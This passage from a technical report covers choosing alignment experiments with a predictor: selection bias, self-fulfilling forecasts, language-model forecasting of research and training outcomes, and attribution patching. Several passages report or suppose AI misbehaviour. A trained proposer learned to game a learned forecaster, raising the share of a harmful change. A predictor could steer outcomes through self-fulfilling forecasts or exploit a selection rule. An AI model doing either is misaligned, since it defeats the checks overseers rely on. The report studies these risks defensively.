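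The loop can also preserve errors. If run E scores zero because the predictor's forecasts are wrong, nobody does it, and the next predictor trains on data that contain no evidence of the mistake. Over successive rounds, the errors that survive are the ones that lead researchers away from the evidence against them. This can happen without any reward for consequences, and a harmful error could persist in the same way as an innocent one. Reserving a tenth of the runs for low-scoring experiments guards against this too.

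The safety theorem covers one training process at a time. If it limited the chance of producing a dangerous predictor to one in a thousand per process, the risk over fifty rounds of retraining could still reach almost 5%.

### Learning from data that the predictor helped choose

Choosing the data also raises a purely statistical question, which is whether the choice distorts what a learner concludes from them. For an ideal Bayesian reasoner it does not. Let t be a theory, x₁ to xₙ the runs and y₁ to yₙ their outcomes. Then

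$$P(t \mid x_{1:n}, y_{1:n}) \propto P(t)\prod_{k=1}^{n} P(x_k \mid \text{earlier record})\,P(y_k \mid x_k, t)$$

The first factor in the product is the probability that the scaffold chose run k. It depends only on the earlier record, so it is the same for every theory and cancels out. The reasoner can ignore why the scaffold picked a run and look only at what happened.

This fails if something outside the record influenced the choice. Suppose a researcher tries run A informally, sees refusals drop sharply, and then proposes the official version without logging the trial. The proposal is then evidence for the one-direction theory. Leaving out crashed runs causes a similar problem if crashes are more likely under some theories than others. The 2026 design allows for this in principle, because it models which statement entered the dataset as well as whether the statement is true.

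An ordinary neural network has no such protection. Consider an invented pool of 100 interventions. Twenty target late layers of the network, and half of those would make refusals collapse. The other 80 target early layers and none would, so the overall rate is 10%. Late interventions are more informative, so the scaffold runs 16 of them and only 4 early ones, and refusals collapse in 8 of the 20 runs. A network trained on these results and asked about an intervention without being told the layer would learn to answer about 40%.

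Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth analysed this bias in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021) and derived weights that remove it. The basic idea is to give more weight to results that were less likely to enter the dataset. In the example, the scaffold ran 80% of the late interventions and 5% of the early ones, so each late result gets a weight of 1.25 and each early one a weight of 20. The 8 collapses then count as 10 out of 100, which is the correct rate. Such weights require a scaffold that picks runs at random with known probabilities. If it always picks the run with the highest score, some runs have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for their missing results.

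The correction doesn't always help. Farquhar and colleagues found that the bias can improve large neural networks trained on little data, because it counteracts the error from overfitting. This may apply to a predictor that learns from a few hundred alignment experiments. Researchers could test the predictor on a small set of randomly chosen runs to see whether its forecasts are too high or too low for ordinary interventions.

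### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a predictor that never trains on the results of a research project can influence them, because people read its forecasts. If it gives a new training recipe a 10% chance of beating the old one by December, the team may give the recipe few chips, and the recipe will probably fail. When the experiment is an intervention on a frozen network, the forecast may affect whether anyone runs it, but not the result.

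Bengio and colleagues require a released forecast to remain correct once people have reacted to it. If q is the forecast for a statement y in context x, and do(·) marks the act of releasing it, the condition is

$$q = Q(y \mid x, \text{do}(\text{release } q))$$

Several values may meet this condition, or none. They illustrate the danger with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step to the right equals the released forecast when the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the number without ever being wrong.

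The formal version of consequence-invariance limits this. It roughly requires that swapping two futures that were equally likely at the outset swaps the predictor's answers in the same way. In the example, left and right are mirror images, so a push to the right at position 3 requires an equal push to the left at position −3. Steering the number to 5 would require pushes to the right at both positions, which breaks the symmetry. Steering it to 0 would not, so the condition does not rule that out. The condition applies to the ideal predictor and to the training process, and a real predictor can still violate it through ordinary errors.

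When several forecasts would each come true if made, the 2026 design lets the scaffold choose between them by an audited rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to allowing any choice, because a capable system might learn to exploit the rule. He proposes that the predictor report a set of probabilities instead.

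In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. An answer of 0.1 would become correct once announced, and so would 0.9. Requiring the predictor to announce a set that contains the resulting probability doesn't remove the choice, because the sets {0.1} and {0.9} both qualify. The range from 0 to 1 also qualifies but gives her no information.

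Heitzig therefore asks for more. People who receive a set may narrow it down and act on part of it. Let f(C′) be the probability of the event if people act on C′. The reported set C must contain exactly the probabilities that such readings can produce:

$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\}$$

By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, there is a smallest set with this property, and the predictor reports it. The calculation starts from what would happen if the predictor gave no answer, adds the results of announcing that value, and repeats this step until nothing new appears.

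This might work as follows for the training recipe, again with invented numbers. Without a forecast, the new recipe has a 30% chance of beating the old one. If the team hears 30%, it cuts the budget a little and the chance falls to 20%. Hearing 20% would lower it to 15%, and so on down to 10%, where announcing the forecast no longer changes the chance. Heitzig shows that, under a mild assumption about how people react, the answer is the interval between the starting value and the end point, here 10% to 30%.

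Suppose that a forecast of 0.8 would also come true if announced. The interval excludes it because a team that starts from 0.3 never reaches it with this method. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but it gives a wider range.

He also rejects the 2025 approach of asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. The person asking does read it, so the answer describes the wrong world. The objection is fair for the recipe, where the 0.3 is true only as long as nobody hears it, but it doesn't apply to an intervention on a frozen network, where the result is the same whether or not anyone reads the answer.

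A set of probabilities is awkward for choosing experiments, because calculating expected information gain requires a single probability for each outcome. The scaffold could calculate the lowest and highest expected information gain that the set allows for each run, and rank one run above another only when their ranges do not overlap. If the ranges overlap, a rule outside the predictor still has to make the choice, but people can read that rule.

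## Forecasting the outcome of a training experiment

The scaffold needs forecasts of how the candidate runs would turn out, whatever rule it uses to choose among them. These forecasts are most useful for long training runs.

Researchers have tested language models on three versions of the problem: picking the better of two ideas, estimating before a run starts how much an idea will change a score, and forecasting the rest of a run from its beginning. These were general language models, some with extra training on past results, and none was a predictor of the Scientist AI kind.

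### Picking the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods from AI conference papers. The two methods in each pair shared a research goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safety training, and at least three benchmarks. The forecaster read a summary of each method, without the results, and predicted which would win on more of the benchmarks. The test set contained 1,585 pairs that annotators had checked against the original papers. At least one method in every test pair appeared after 1 June 2024, the training data cut-off for the base model, GPT-4.1.

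Without special training, GPT-4.1 picked the winning method 51.9% of the time, even though it could search for related papers and read their summaries. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did about as badly. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs of methods, and its accuracy rose to 77%. The same training raised an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, only from 45% to 53.7%, so the training pairs probably don't contain a simple cue that identifies the winner. Scores below 50% are possible because the researchers asked every question twice, with the methods in opposite order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong.

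To compare the system with people, the researchers gave 25 experts 45 pairs on five topics, including alignment. Five experts judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right for 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best expert on each topic in hindsight raises the human score to 27 (60%). The sample of 45 pairs is too small to show whether the system beats the best experts.

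A harder test used ideas that nobody had published, so the system could not have seen them. Researchers in an earlier study had implemented 35 ideas, about half of them written by a language model, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues compared each idea with its baseline and dropped the ties, which left 33 comparisons. The system got 21 right (63.6%). Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the system does better than chance.

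A system can also score well by using shortcuts. Papers usually report that their own method wins, for example, so a forecaster could bet on the newer one. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was similar whether the newer method won or lost, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing summaries reduced accuracy only slightly. They also had a language model suggest other features that might sway the system, and kept 289. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when the winning method had more of a given feature and 68.5% when the losing method did. Some of the system's skill therefore seems to come from preferring methods that look complex or specialized.

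Such a system could help a laboratory decide which of two training recipes to try first, but it doesn't estimate how much better that recipe would be or whether the difference would justify running the experiment.

### Forecasting the size of an effect

Bansal and colleagues, whose study also included the test of swapping implementers, asked models to forecast the size of the change. They used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, including predicting taxi fares, identifying dog breeds and flagging toxic comments. Each task started with a working program that scored near the middle of the leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to it, then two further changes to each of the four new programs. This produced 288 ideas, and the analysis covers 269 of them because some runs failed and some forecasts were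 unusable.

The researchers asked for half of the ideas to worsen the score, the way a sensible proposal sometimes does. Otherwise, a forecaster could have done well by always predicting a small improvement. The models often misjudged their own proposals. When asked for an improvement, Fable produced one 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%.

Five models then forecast every result. Each received the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact code change, and predicted the new score. Because the tasks use different scales, the researchers expressed each score change in standard deviations (σ) of the score changes on that task, with improvements positive.

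| Forecaster | R² | Slope | Right direction | Estimated share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 36% |

R² measures how closely the forecasts follow the results, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect straight line. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 0.49, so its forecasts account for about half the variance in the results. The typical error would fall by only about 29%, from 1σ for someone who always predicted the average change to √(1 − 0.49)σ, or about 0.71σ, with the best use of Opus 5.5's forecasts.

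The direction of a change in score was easier to forecast than its size. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas. Every model did better when the researchers excluded changes smaller than 0.25σ, whose sign can depend on how the data was split.

The slope measures how much the forecast rises when the actual change rises by 1σ. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had forecast about 1.2σ on average, and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ. All five models underestimated large effects on average.

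This is partly what a good forecaster should do. Extreme results come partly from things the forecaster could not know, so its forecasts should be less extreme than the results. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49, lower than the 0.61 of Opus 5.5.

Researchers choosing a run have only the forecast, so they need to know how much the actual change rises, on average, for each extra 1σ in the forecast. Dividing R² by the slope gives this figure, which is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80σ, for Opus 5.5 and about 0.62σ for Kimi K3. The large forecasts were therefore somewhat too large, and scaling up the forecasts to correct for the underestimated effects would make them less accurate.

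### How good is the top-ranked idea?

The last column of the table shows a laboratory's estimated gain from running only the idea with the highest forecast. Bansal and colleagues assume that forecasts and results both follow bell curves and are linearly related. An idea whose forecast is z standard deviations above the average forecast then has an expected result √R² × z standard deviations above the average result. For Opus 5.5, R² is 0.49, so the expected result is 0.70z standard deviations above average.

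Suppose there are 12 ideas, and the forecasts have a correlation of 0.70 with the results. The highest of 12 values drawn from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the idea with the best result should be about 1.63σ above the average idea. The idea with the highest forecast should be 0.70 × 1.63, or about 1.14σ, above the average idea. Picking the top-ranked idea gets 70% of the possible gain on average, however many ideas there are.

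The formula behind the 70% measures gains over the average idea, but a laboratory cares about gains over its current program. If the average idea lowered the score by 1σ, the top-ranked idea would beat the current program by only 0.14σ, compared with 0.63σ for the best idea. The bell curve is also a rough fit, because most of the changes in the study were close to zero and a few exceeded 3σ.

Accuracy also varied widely by task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. By the same formula, GPT-6 Astra's top-ranked idea would capture about 90% of the possible gain on the tabular task and about 14% on the leaf task. A laboratory starting on a new kind of experiment would not know in advance how accurate the model's predictions would be.

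Forecasts for individual ideas show a similar range. One task was to predict which requests for a free pizza would succeed, and one idea added a column showing whether the giver's username was known. The score rose by 2.75σ, probably because a request with a known giver is likely to have succeeded. Opus 5.5 had forecast a rise of 2.96σ, and Kimi K3 a fall. On dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large weights as a change that would lower the score. Opus 5.5 agreed and forecast −1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ.

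More reasoning helped only the three strongest models. Opus 5.5 improved from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. The same three models did worse without the code change in the prompt, which matters when deciding whether a scaffold should ask for a forecast before or after somebody writes the script. The researchers found no sign that models favoured their own ideas.

Nobody knows how high R² could go on these tasks. Each idea was tested only once, so part of every measured change is noise that no forecaster could predict.

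### Learning from earlier experiments

A laboratory usually has a log of related experiments, which the forecasters in that study did not get. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested forecasts made with such a log. In this benchmark, people and models propose series of experiments on AI research problems, and a separate coding model runs them. The forecasting test used 1,173 experiments from 120 of these series, covering four tasks. The forecaster read the task, the proposed experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same series, then predicted the proposed experiment's score.

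They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores earlier in the series, and capped the result at 2. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.561. To estimate the unavoidable error, they ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each with fresh random seeds. A forecaster that knew the true average score would still have an error of about 0.211. The actual minimum is higher because this estimate leaves out differences in how the coding model implements the same description.

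The best models have closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and this limit, reaching an error near 0.41. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, but their curve assumes that the error will eventually reach the limit.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the record itself helps. Its 2,653 experiments took about 172,000 GPU-hours and came from nine settings, including training small language models from scratch, training larger ones further, and making a model run faster. A language model, by default Claude Opus 5, forecast how much each change would improve a score relative to a fixed starting recipe.

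The forecasts were scored by Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With no earlier experiments in the prompt, the forecasts averaged 0.51 across five settings. With earlier experiments from the same setting, the average rose to 0.77. Experiments from other settings also helped. In five settings where researchers trained small models from scratch, 244 experiments from the other four raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

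Better rankings led to better choices. When the forecaster picked 3 of 16 candidates, records from the same setting reduced the average shortfall from the best available result by 58%, and records from other settings reduced it by 52%.

Having a record of past results affected scores more than the choice of model. In one setting, 13 language models scored between −0.36 and 0.62 without a record and between 0.64 and 0.90 with one. Increasing Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting, without a record, only raised its score from 0.61 to 0.65. The benefit of a record is encouraging for a predictor, because the scaffold can include past results in its questions.

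Records of past experiments can mislead when the settings differ. Muon, a method for updating a model's weights, had mostly helped in other settings. A simple program that copied the results of the most similar past experiments therefore forecast that a variant of Muon would improve a model called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But Nanochat's recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without any records, had forecast that the variant would make the model worse by 0.035.

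A fixed record can also go out of date as the proposed experiments change. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose changes to training recipes. Its reward was mainly the gain that a second language model forecast after reading 100 past experiments. Early in training, the forecaster correctly ordered pairs of proposals 72% of the time. By the end, this had fallen to 37%, worse than chance, because the proposer had learned to make proposals that the forecaster overrated. In one case, the forecaster predicted that a harmful change to Nanochat would help, and the share of Nanochat proposals that used it rose from 30% to 79%.

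The researchers then paused training to run the proposals with the highest forecasts and added the results to the record. The forecaster's accuracy stayed at 61%, and the share of proposals with the harmful change fell to 8%. Running randomly chosen proposals instead produced a worse proposer. This is direct evidence that an experiment generator can learn to exploit a predictor's overestimates. It also suggests that a laboratory should spend some of its runs checking the most promising forecasts.

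### Forecasting the rest of a run

Once a training run has started, its learning curve provides evidence about the outcome. A learning curve plots a measurement, such as the model's error on its training text, against training progress. Researchers have long extrapolated these curves by fitting mathematical functions to the first part.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can forecast training curves better by also reading about the experiment. They collected 682 real training runs. Of these, 150 trained models from scratch on large amounts of text (pretraining), 150 trained existing models further on examples (fine-tuning) and 150 used reinforcement learning. The other 232 were mixed runs that individual users had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. For each run, the forecaster received the first 20% of the curve,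 the settings, a description and parts of the code, and forecast the curve at eight later points.

The skill score compares each forecast with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the last visible value will not change. If that assumption is off by 0.10 on average and the forecast is off by 0.034, the forecast has 34% of the error and a skill of 0.66. A forecast with a skill of 0 is no better than assuming no change, and one with a negative skill is worse.

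| Forecaster | Loss curves | Reward curves | Runs uploaded by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Best curve-fitting method | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Loss is the model's error on its training text. It usually falls smoothly, so the visible part of the curve provides most of the information needed to forecast the rest. Access to the settings and code improved language models' loss forecasts little. Their main advantage over curve-fitting methods was that they needed less of the run. After 10% of it, the two strongest language models had a skill above 0.5, while the best curve-fitting method, a neural network built for extrapolating learning curves, had 0.18.

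Reward curves in reinforcement learning are noisier than fine-tuning loss curves. Reading the experiment's description and code helped more with them, raising Claude Opus 5's skill from 0.33 to 0.43. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the best model on fine-tuning loss, with a skill of 0.65, but scored −0.15 on rewards, so doing well on one kind of curve did not guarantee doing well on another.

The runs that users uploaded were hard for every method to forecast, mainly because users had logged so few measurements. Thinning the detailed logs from other projects to the same density and matching the noise reproduced 95% of the gap between the two groups in how well a smooth curve could fit the runs. A laboratory that wants good forecasts should therefore log measurements often.

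Earlier runs also helped here. The researchers searched a database of 1,726 past runs for the three with the most similar settings, excluding runs from the same set of comparisons, and put their full curves into GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt. This cut the model's error on loss curves by 39%. With a database of only 17 runs, the improvement was about 10% and may have been due to chance. A specialized curve-fitting network did about as well when given the same three runs, so the benefit comes mostly from the extra data. Giving the language models a sandbox and literature search instead made each forecast up to 18 times as expensive and changed the skill by at most 0.11.

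Small models can also learn to forecast loss curves. Zhao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on fewer than a thousand public runs, and it matched Claude Opus 5 on this task. None of the small models they trained this way beat repeating the last value on the benchmark's reward curves, and training on more public runs made them worse. A laboratory could use a narrow tool instead of a general language model, at least for loss curves.

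None of the methods reliably predicted which training runs would fail. The researchers mixed 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 similar runs that did not. When the failure was 2% of the run's budget away, the best language models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about 73% of the time. Curve-fitting methods did no better than chance. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best usable monitor caught 41% of the failures. One monitor did better, but only because it tracked the same quantity that the researchers had used to label many of the failures. They suggest looking for warnings in the gradients, saved models and outputs, which ordinary logs leave out.

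### Stopping runs early

A forecast made partway through a run is useful if it lets researchers stop the run. Zhao and colleagues tested this in two pilots.

In the first, they trained 72 copies of a small model with different settings. In half of the copies, a code change froze part of the network too late to affect the first 20% of the loss curve. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and predicted which run in each of 36 pairs, one with the change and one without, would end with the lower loss. Both were right on all 36. Picking whichever run had the lower loss at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also forecast that the change would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

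The other pilot replayed recorded runs. The researchers took groups of runs that differed in a few settings, showed the forecaster the first 20% of each, and continued only the runs with the best forecasts. If a group contains n runs and the researchers continue m of them, the compute used, as a share of training them all, is

$$0.2 + 0.8\,\frac{m}{n}$$

If one of eight runs is continued, this is 0.3, a saving of 70%. On ten groups of runs from two open pretraining projects, Marin and DCLM, the researchers continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol forecast would end best. On average, its final loss was above the group's best by no more than 1% of the range between the best and worst runs. A simpler rule, continuing the runs that were already ahead, had to keep a quarter of the Marin runs and half of the DCLM runs to do as well. Choosing by forecast used 33.5% less compute than this rule on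 Marin and 42.6% less on DCLM, and about two thirds less than training every run to the end.

For fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning runs, the same method did no better than continuing the runs currently in the lead. This limits the method's usefulness for alignment research, where many training experiments are of these kinds. For example, in the comparison of training recipes for sycophancy, one copy of the model learns from rewards for approval.

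Stopping early is also a problem for such an experiment because the researchers want to test the finished models, and a run that stops at 20% leaves only a partly trained one. Stopping the runs forecast to do poorly can leave the predictor's errors uncorrected, as skipping low-scoring runs can.

### What the scores leave out

These tests measure loss, reward, competition scores and benchmark results, but not whether a forecaster can tell if the trained model will be honest or safe.

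In the sycophancy experiment, a forecaster could correctly predict that the approval reward will rise from 0.6 to 0.8 without predicting whether the answers will become more accurate or the model will learn to flatter its raters. To replace the run, the forecaster would have to predict how often the finished model endorses false claims. Forecasting skill may not transfer to that question, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's skill at predicting loss did not even transfer to reward.

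The study by Wen and colleagues is the most relevant to safety, because some of its pairs were methods for breaking or improving a model's safeguards. For these pairs too, the forecaster only had to predict which method would score higher on a published benchmark. Lin and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that neither predicted nor measured gains guarantee that a change is safe.

The forecasters returned a choice, a single number or a range, while the scaffold needs the probability of a stated outcome. Code can convert one to the other given the typical size of the errors. For example, if Opus 5.5 forecasts a gain of 1σ on one of the Kaggle tasks, and ideas change the score by zero on average, the expected gain is 0.80σ with a typical error of 0.71σ. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of an improvement is about 87%. Calculating expected information gain also requires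 a forecast under each theory, and none of these studies asked models to forecast a result assuming a particular theory was true.

The forecasters were mostly commercial language models, whose developers train them to complete tasks and do not require consequence-invariance or probabilities that agree with each other. Two cases, the GPT-4.1 system of Wen and colleagues and the small curve-reading models of Zhao and colleagues, were trained specifically to forecast. As with Ibis0, their training signal depended only on results already on record. For Scientist AI, contextualization could label the logged curves as facts, but the winners and losers in the conference pairs would be claims. A language model had extracted these labels from the papers, and annotators found that 11% were wrong in a first check of 400 test pairs.

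## Estimating the effect of an intervention without performing it

In the studies of training experiments, the forecasters worked from descriptions, code and logs. For interventions on a trained network, researchers can estimate the effect more directly from the weights. The accuracy of these estimates shows how good a forecast can be when it uses the network itself instead of an account of it.

### Swapping one activation at a time

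Activation patching tests whether a component matters by copying its activation from one computation into another. Suppose researchers give a sycophantic model two prompts that ask for the capital of Australia. The user says they think it is Sydney in the first prompt and Canberra in the second, and the model agrees with the user both times. The researchers measure the model's preference with M, its score for "Sydney" minus its score for "Canberra".

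Researchers run the model on both prompts and save all the activations. Then they run the first prompt again, but overwrite one attention head's activation with its value from the second prompt and let the later layers recompute everything that depends on it. If M drops, the head was helping to carry the user's opinion into the answer.

Patching requires a separate forward pass (one run of the network over the prompt) for each component. That is manageable for a thousand attention heads, but researchers often want to test individual neurons separately at every position in the prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion such combinations for Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). At a thousand passes per second, patching them all would take a month for a single pair of prompts, and a reliable result needs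 many pairs.

### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces all these passes with one calculation. Let a be a component's activation on the first prompt and a′ its activation on the second. If the change is small, M responds to it almost in a straight line, and the slope of that line is the gradient of M with respect to a. The estimated effect is therefore the change in activation times the gradient:

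$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds the gradient for every activation in a single backward pass. The whole calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components.

An invented example shows when such an estimate works. An attention head gives the user's suggested answer a score s, which the network converts into an attention weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a number between 0 and 1. Each unit of weight adds 4 to M. The researchers patch the scores of two such heads.

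| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the first prompt | 0.2 | 6 |
| Score on the second prompt | 0.6 | 0 |
| Attention weight before and after the patch | 0.550, 0.646 | 0.998, 0.500 |
| Gradient of M with respect to the score | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
| Estimated effect on M | 0.396 | −0.059 |
| Actual effect on M | 0.383 | −1.990 |

The estimate for head 1 is off by about 3%. For head 2, it is 34 times too small. Head 2 already gives almost all its attention to the user's answer, so a slightly higher or lower score would make almost no difference, and the gradient is close to zero. But the patch moves the score far enough to halve the attention weight. This problem is called saturation.

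An underestimate does more harm than an overestimate. Researchers normally use the estimates to pick the most promising components and then patch those properly, which reveals any that don't matter. Nobody would patch head 2, because its estimate puts it near the bottom of the list, so the error would go unnoticed.

### Correcting the estimates

Kramár and colleagues fixed the attention problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, the weight of head 2 falls by 0.498, and multiplying that change by 4 gives the correct −1.99. Doing this for all the heads together takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

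They also found that a component's direct and indirect effects can cancel. Suppose a component raises M by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99, or 0.01. To reduce this error, they run the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. In a 32-layer network, this would raise the estimate in the example to about 0.04, which is still too low but makes the component less likely to be left off the list.

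Patching random groups of the remaining components gives an upper limit on the largest effect that attribution patching might still have missed. In tests on the Pythia language models, which had up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any other fast method tried, and corrections to the method improved it further.

Later measurements are less encouraging. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with real patches for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest actual effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of actual effects.

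Earlier corrections had looked for the cause in the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the way the rest of the network bends in response to the patch. Correcting only for the curvature at the component itself produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction at all. They instead add the next term of the expansion, where δ is the change a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M:

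$$M(a') - M(a) \approx \delta\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

One additional backward pass computes this term without writing out H. For head 2, this correction improves the estimate only from −0.06 to −0.24, while the actual value is −1.99. Splitting the patch into five small steps and correcting each one gives −1.95. Results on real networks are mixed, as the error rates below show.

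| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, working out which person a sentence refers to | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a larger number | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, working out which person a sentence refers to | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

Recalling facts remained the hardest task on every model Zhang and Wang tested it on, which is a concern for questions like the one about Australia's capital. A single correction also made the estimates for Pythia-410M much worse, because the patches were too large for it. An older method averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. It was about as accurate as the five-step correction on small models, but Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8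 billion parameters or more.

Dividing the size of the correction by the original estimate gives a reliability score, where a higher score means a less reliable estimate. Zhang and Wang recommend checking components that score above 0.3. Head 2 in the example scores about 3. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by actual effect but 27th by estimated effect. Its estimate was 4.4 times too small and its score was 1.32. The correction moved it up to 12th.

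*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses real patches to correct the estimates. On a given prompt, the estimates for many components err in the same direction, so the method patches a small sample of components and shifts all the other estimates by the sample's median error. On a 9-billion-parameter model, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. Each component also tends to have a similar error across prompts for the same task. Learning those errors from a few prompts reduced the error in the average effects on a factual task by 75% to 79%.

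Estimates that are accurate for one model may be inaccurate for another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and actual effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in one and 0.089 in the other.

Scores that leave out the rest of the network can be even less accurate. *reward-lens* (2026) examines reward models, which rate answers during the training of other models. It compares how much each component adds directly to the final rating with the effect of patching that component. Across six kinds of preference, the rank correlation between the two was never above 0.3, and it was negative for three. On one helpfulness test, the components that added most to the rating were in the last layers and had almost no effect when patched, while the largest patching effects came from the first two layers.

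All these methods estimate the effect of changing one component at a time. Changing two together adds an interaction term, and the number of such terms grows with the square of the number of components.

### Removing training data without retraining

Researchers may want to know which training examples made a model sycophantic. The direct test is to remove some examples and retrain the model. An influence function estimates the result without retraining.

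The method gives every training example a weight, normally 1, and treats the trained model's output f as a function of all the weights. Removing an example means reducing its weight to 0. Just as in attribution patching, the estimate assumes a straight line:

$$f(w) \approx f(1,\dots,1) + \sum_i (w_i - 1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

In the simplest case, the model is the average of its training data. The average of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. The gradient for an example is its distance from the average divided by the number of examples, which is 6/4, or 1.5, for the 10. Subtracting 1.5 from 4 gives an estimate of 2.5 for the average without the 10, while the true average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. With 100 numbers averaging 4, removing a 10 gives an estimate of 3.940 and a true value of 3.939. The approximation works well when the removed data make up a small share of the total.

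For a network, the hard part is calculating the gradient. If the training error has a single lowest point, as in linear regression, a formula gives how that point moves when an example's weight changes. The formula requires the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every parameter. For the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the matrix would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also doesn't strictly apply, because a large network's error has many low points and the one that training reaches depends on the path it takes.

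Chance differences between training runs add another error, which no method that considers only the data can predict.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, dealt with both problems. They fixed the random choices, such as the order of the data, so that the same data always produced the same model. They then calculated the exact gradient by working backwards through every training step. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this takes about as much computation as the training itself, and a single calculation gives predictions for the removal of any set of examples. The training procedure has to be smooth, meaning that a tiny change in an example's weight must not change the result wildly, so some standard recipes need adjusting first.

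Researchers usually test such methods with the linear datamodeling score. They train many models, each on a random subset of the data. For each test question, they calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across these models, then average the correlations.

| Method | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Image classifier, random 1% of data removed, same random seed | 0.96 |
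| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, a language model, random 1% of instruction data removed, same seed | 0.97 |
| MAGIC | Model with 86 million parameters, whole training run | 0.17–0.22 |
| MAGIC | Model with 152 million parameters, windows of 100 training steps | 0.86–0.99 |
| Influence functions averaged over ten models | GPT-2, random half of the data removed, average of five seeds | 0.46 |

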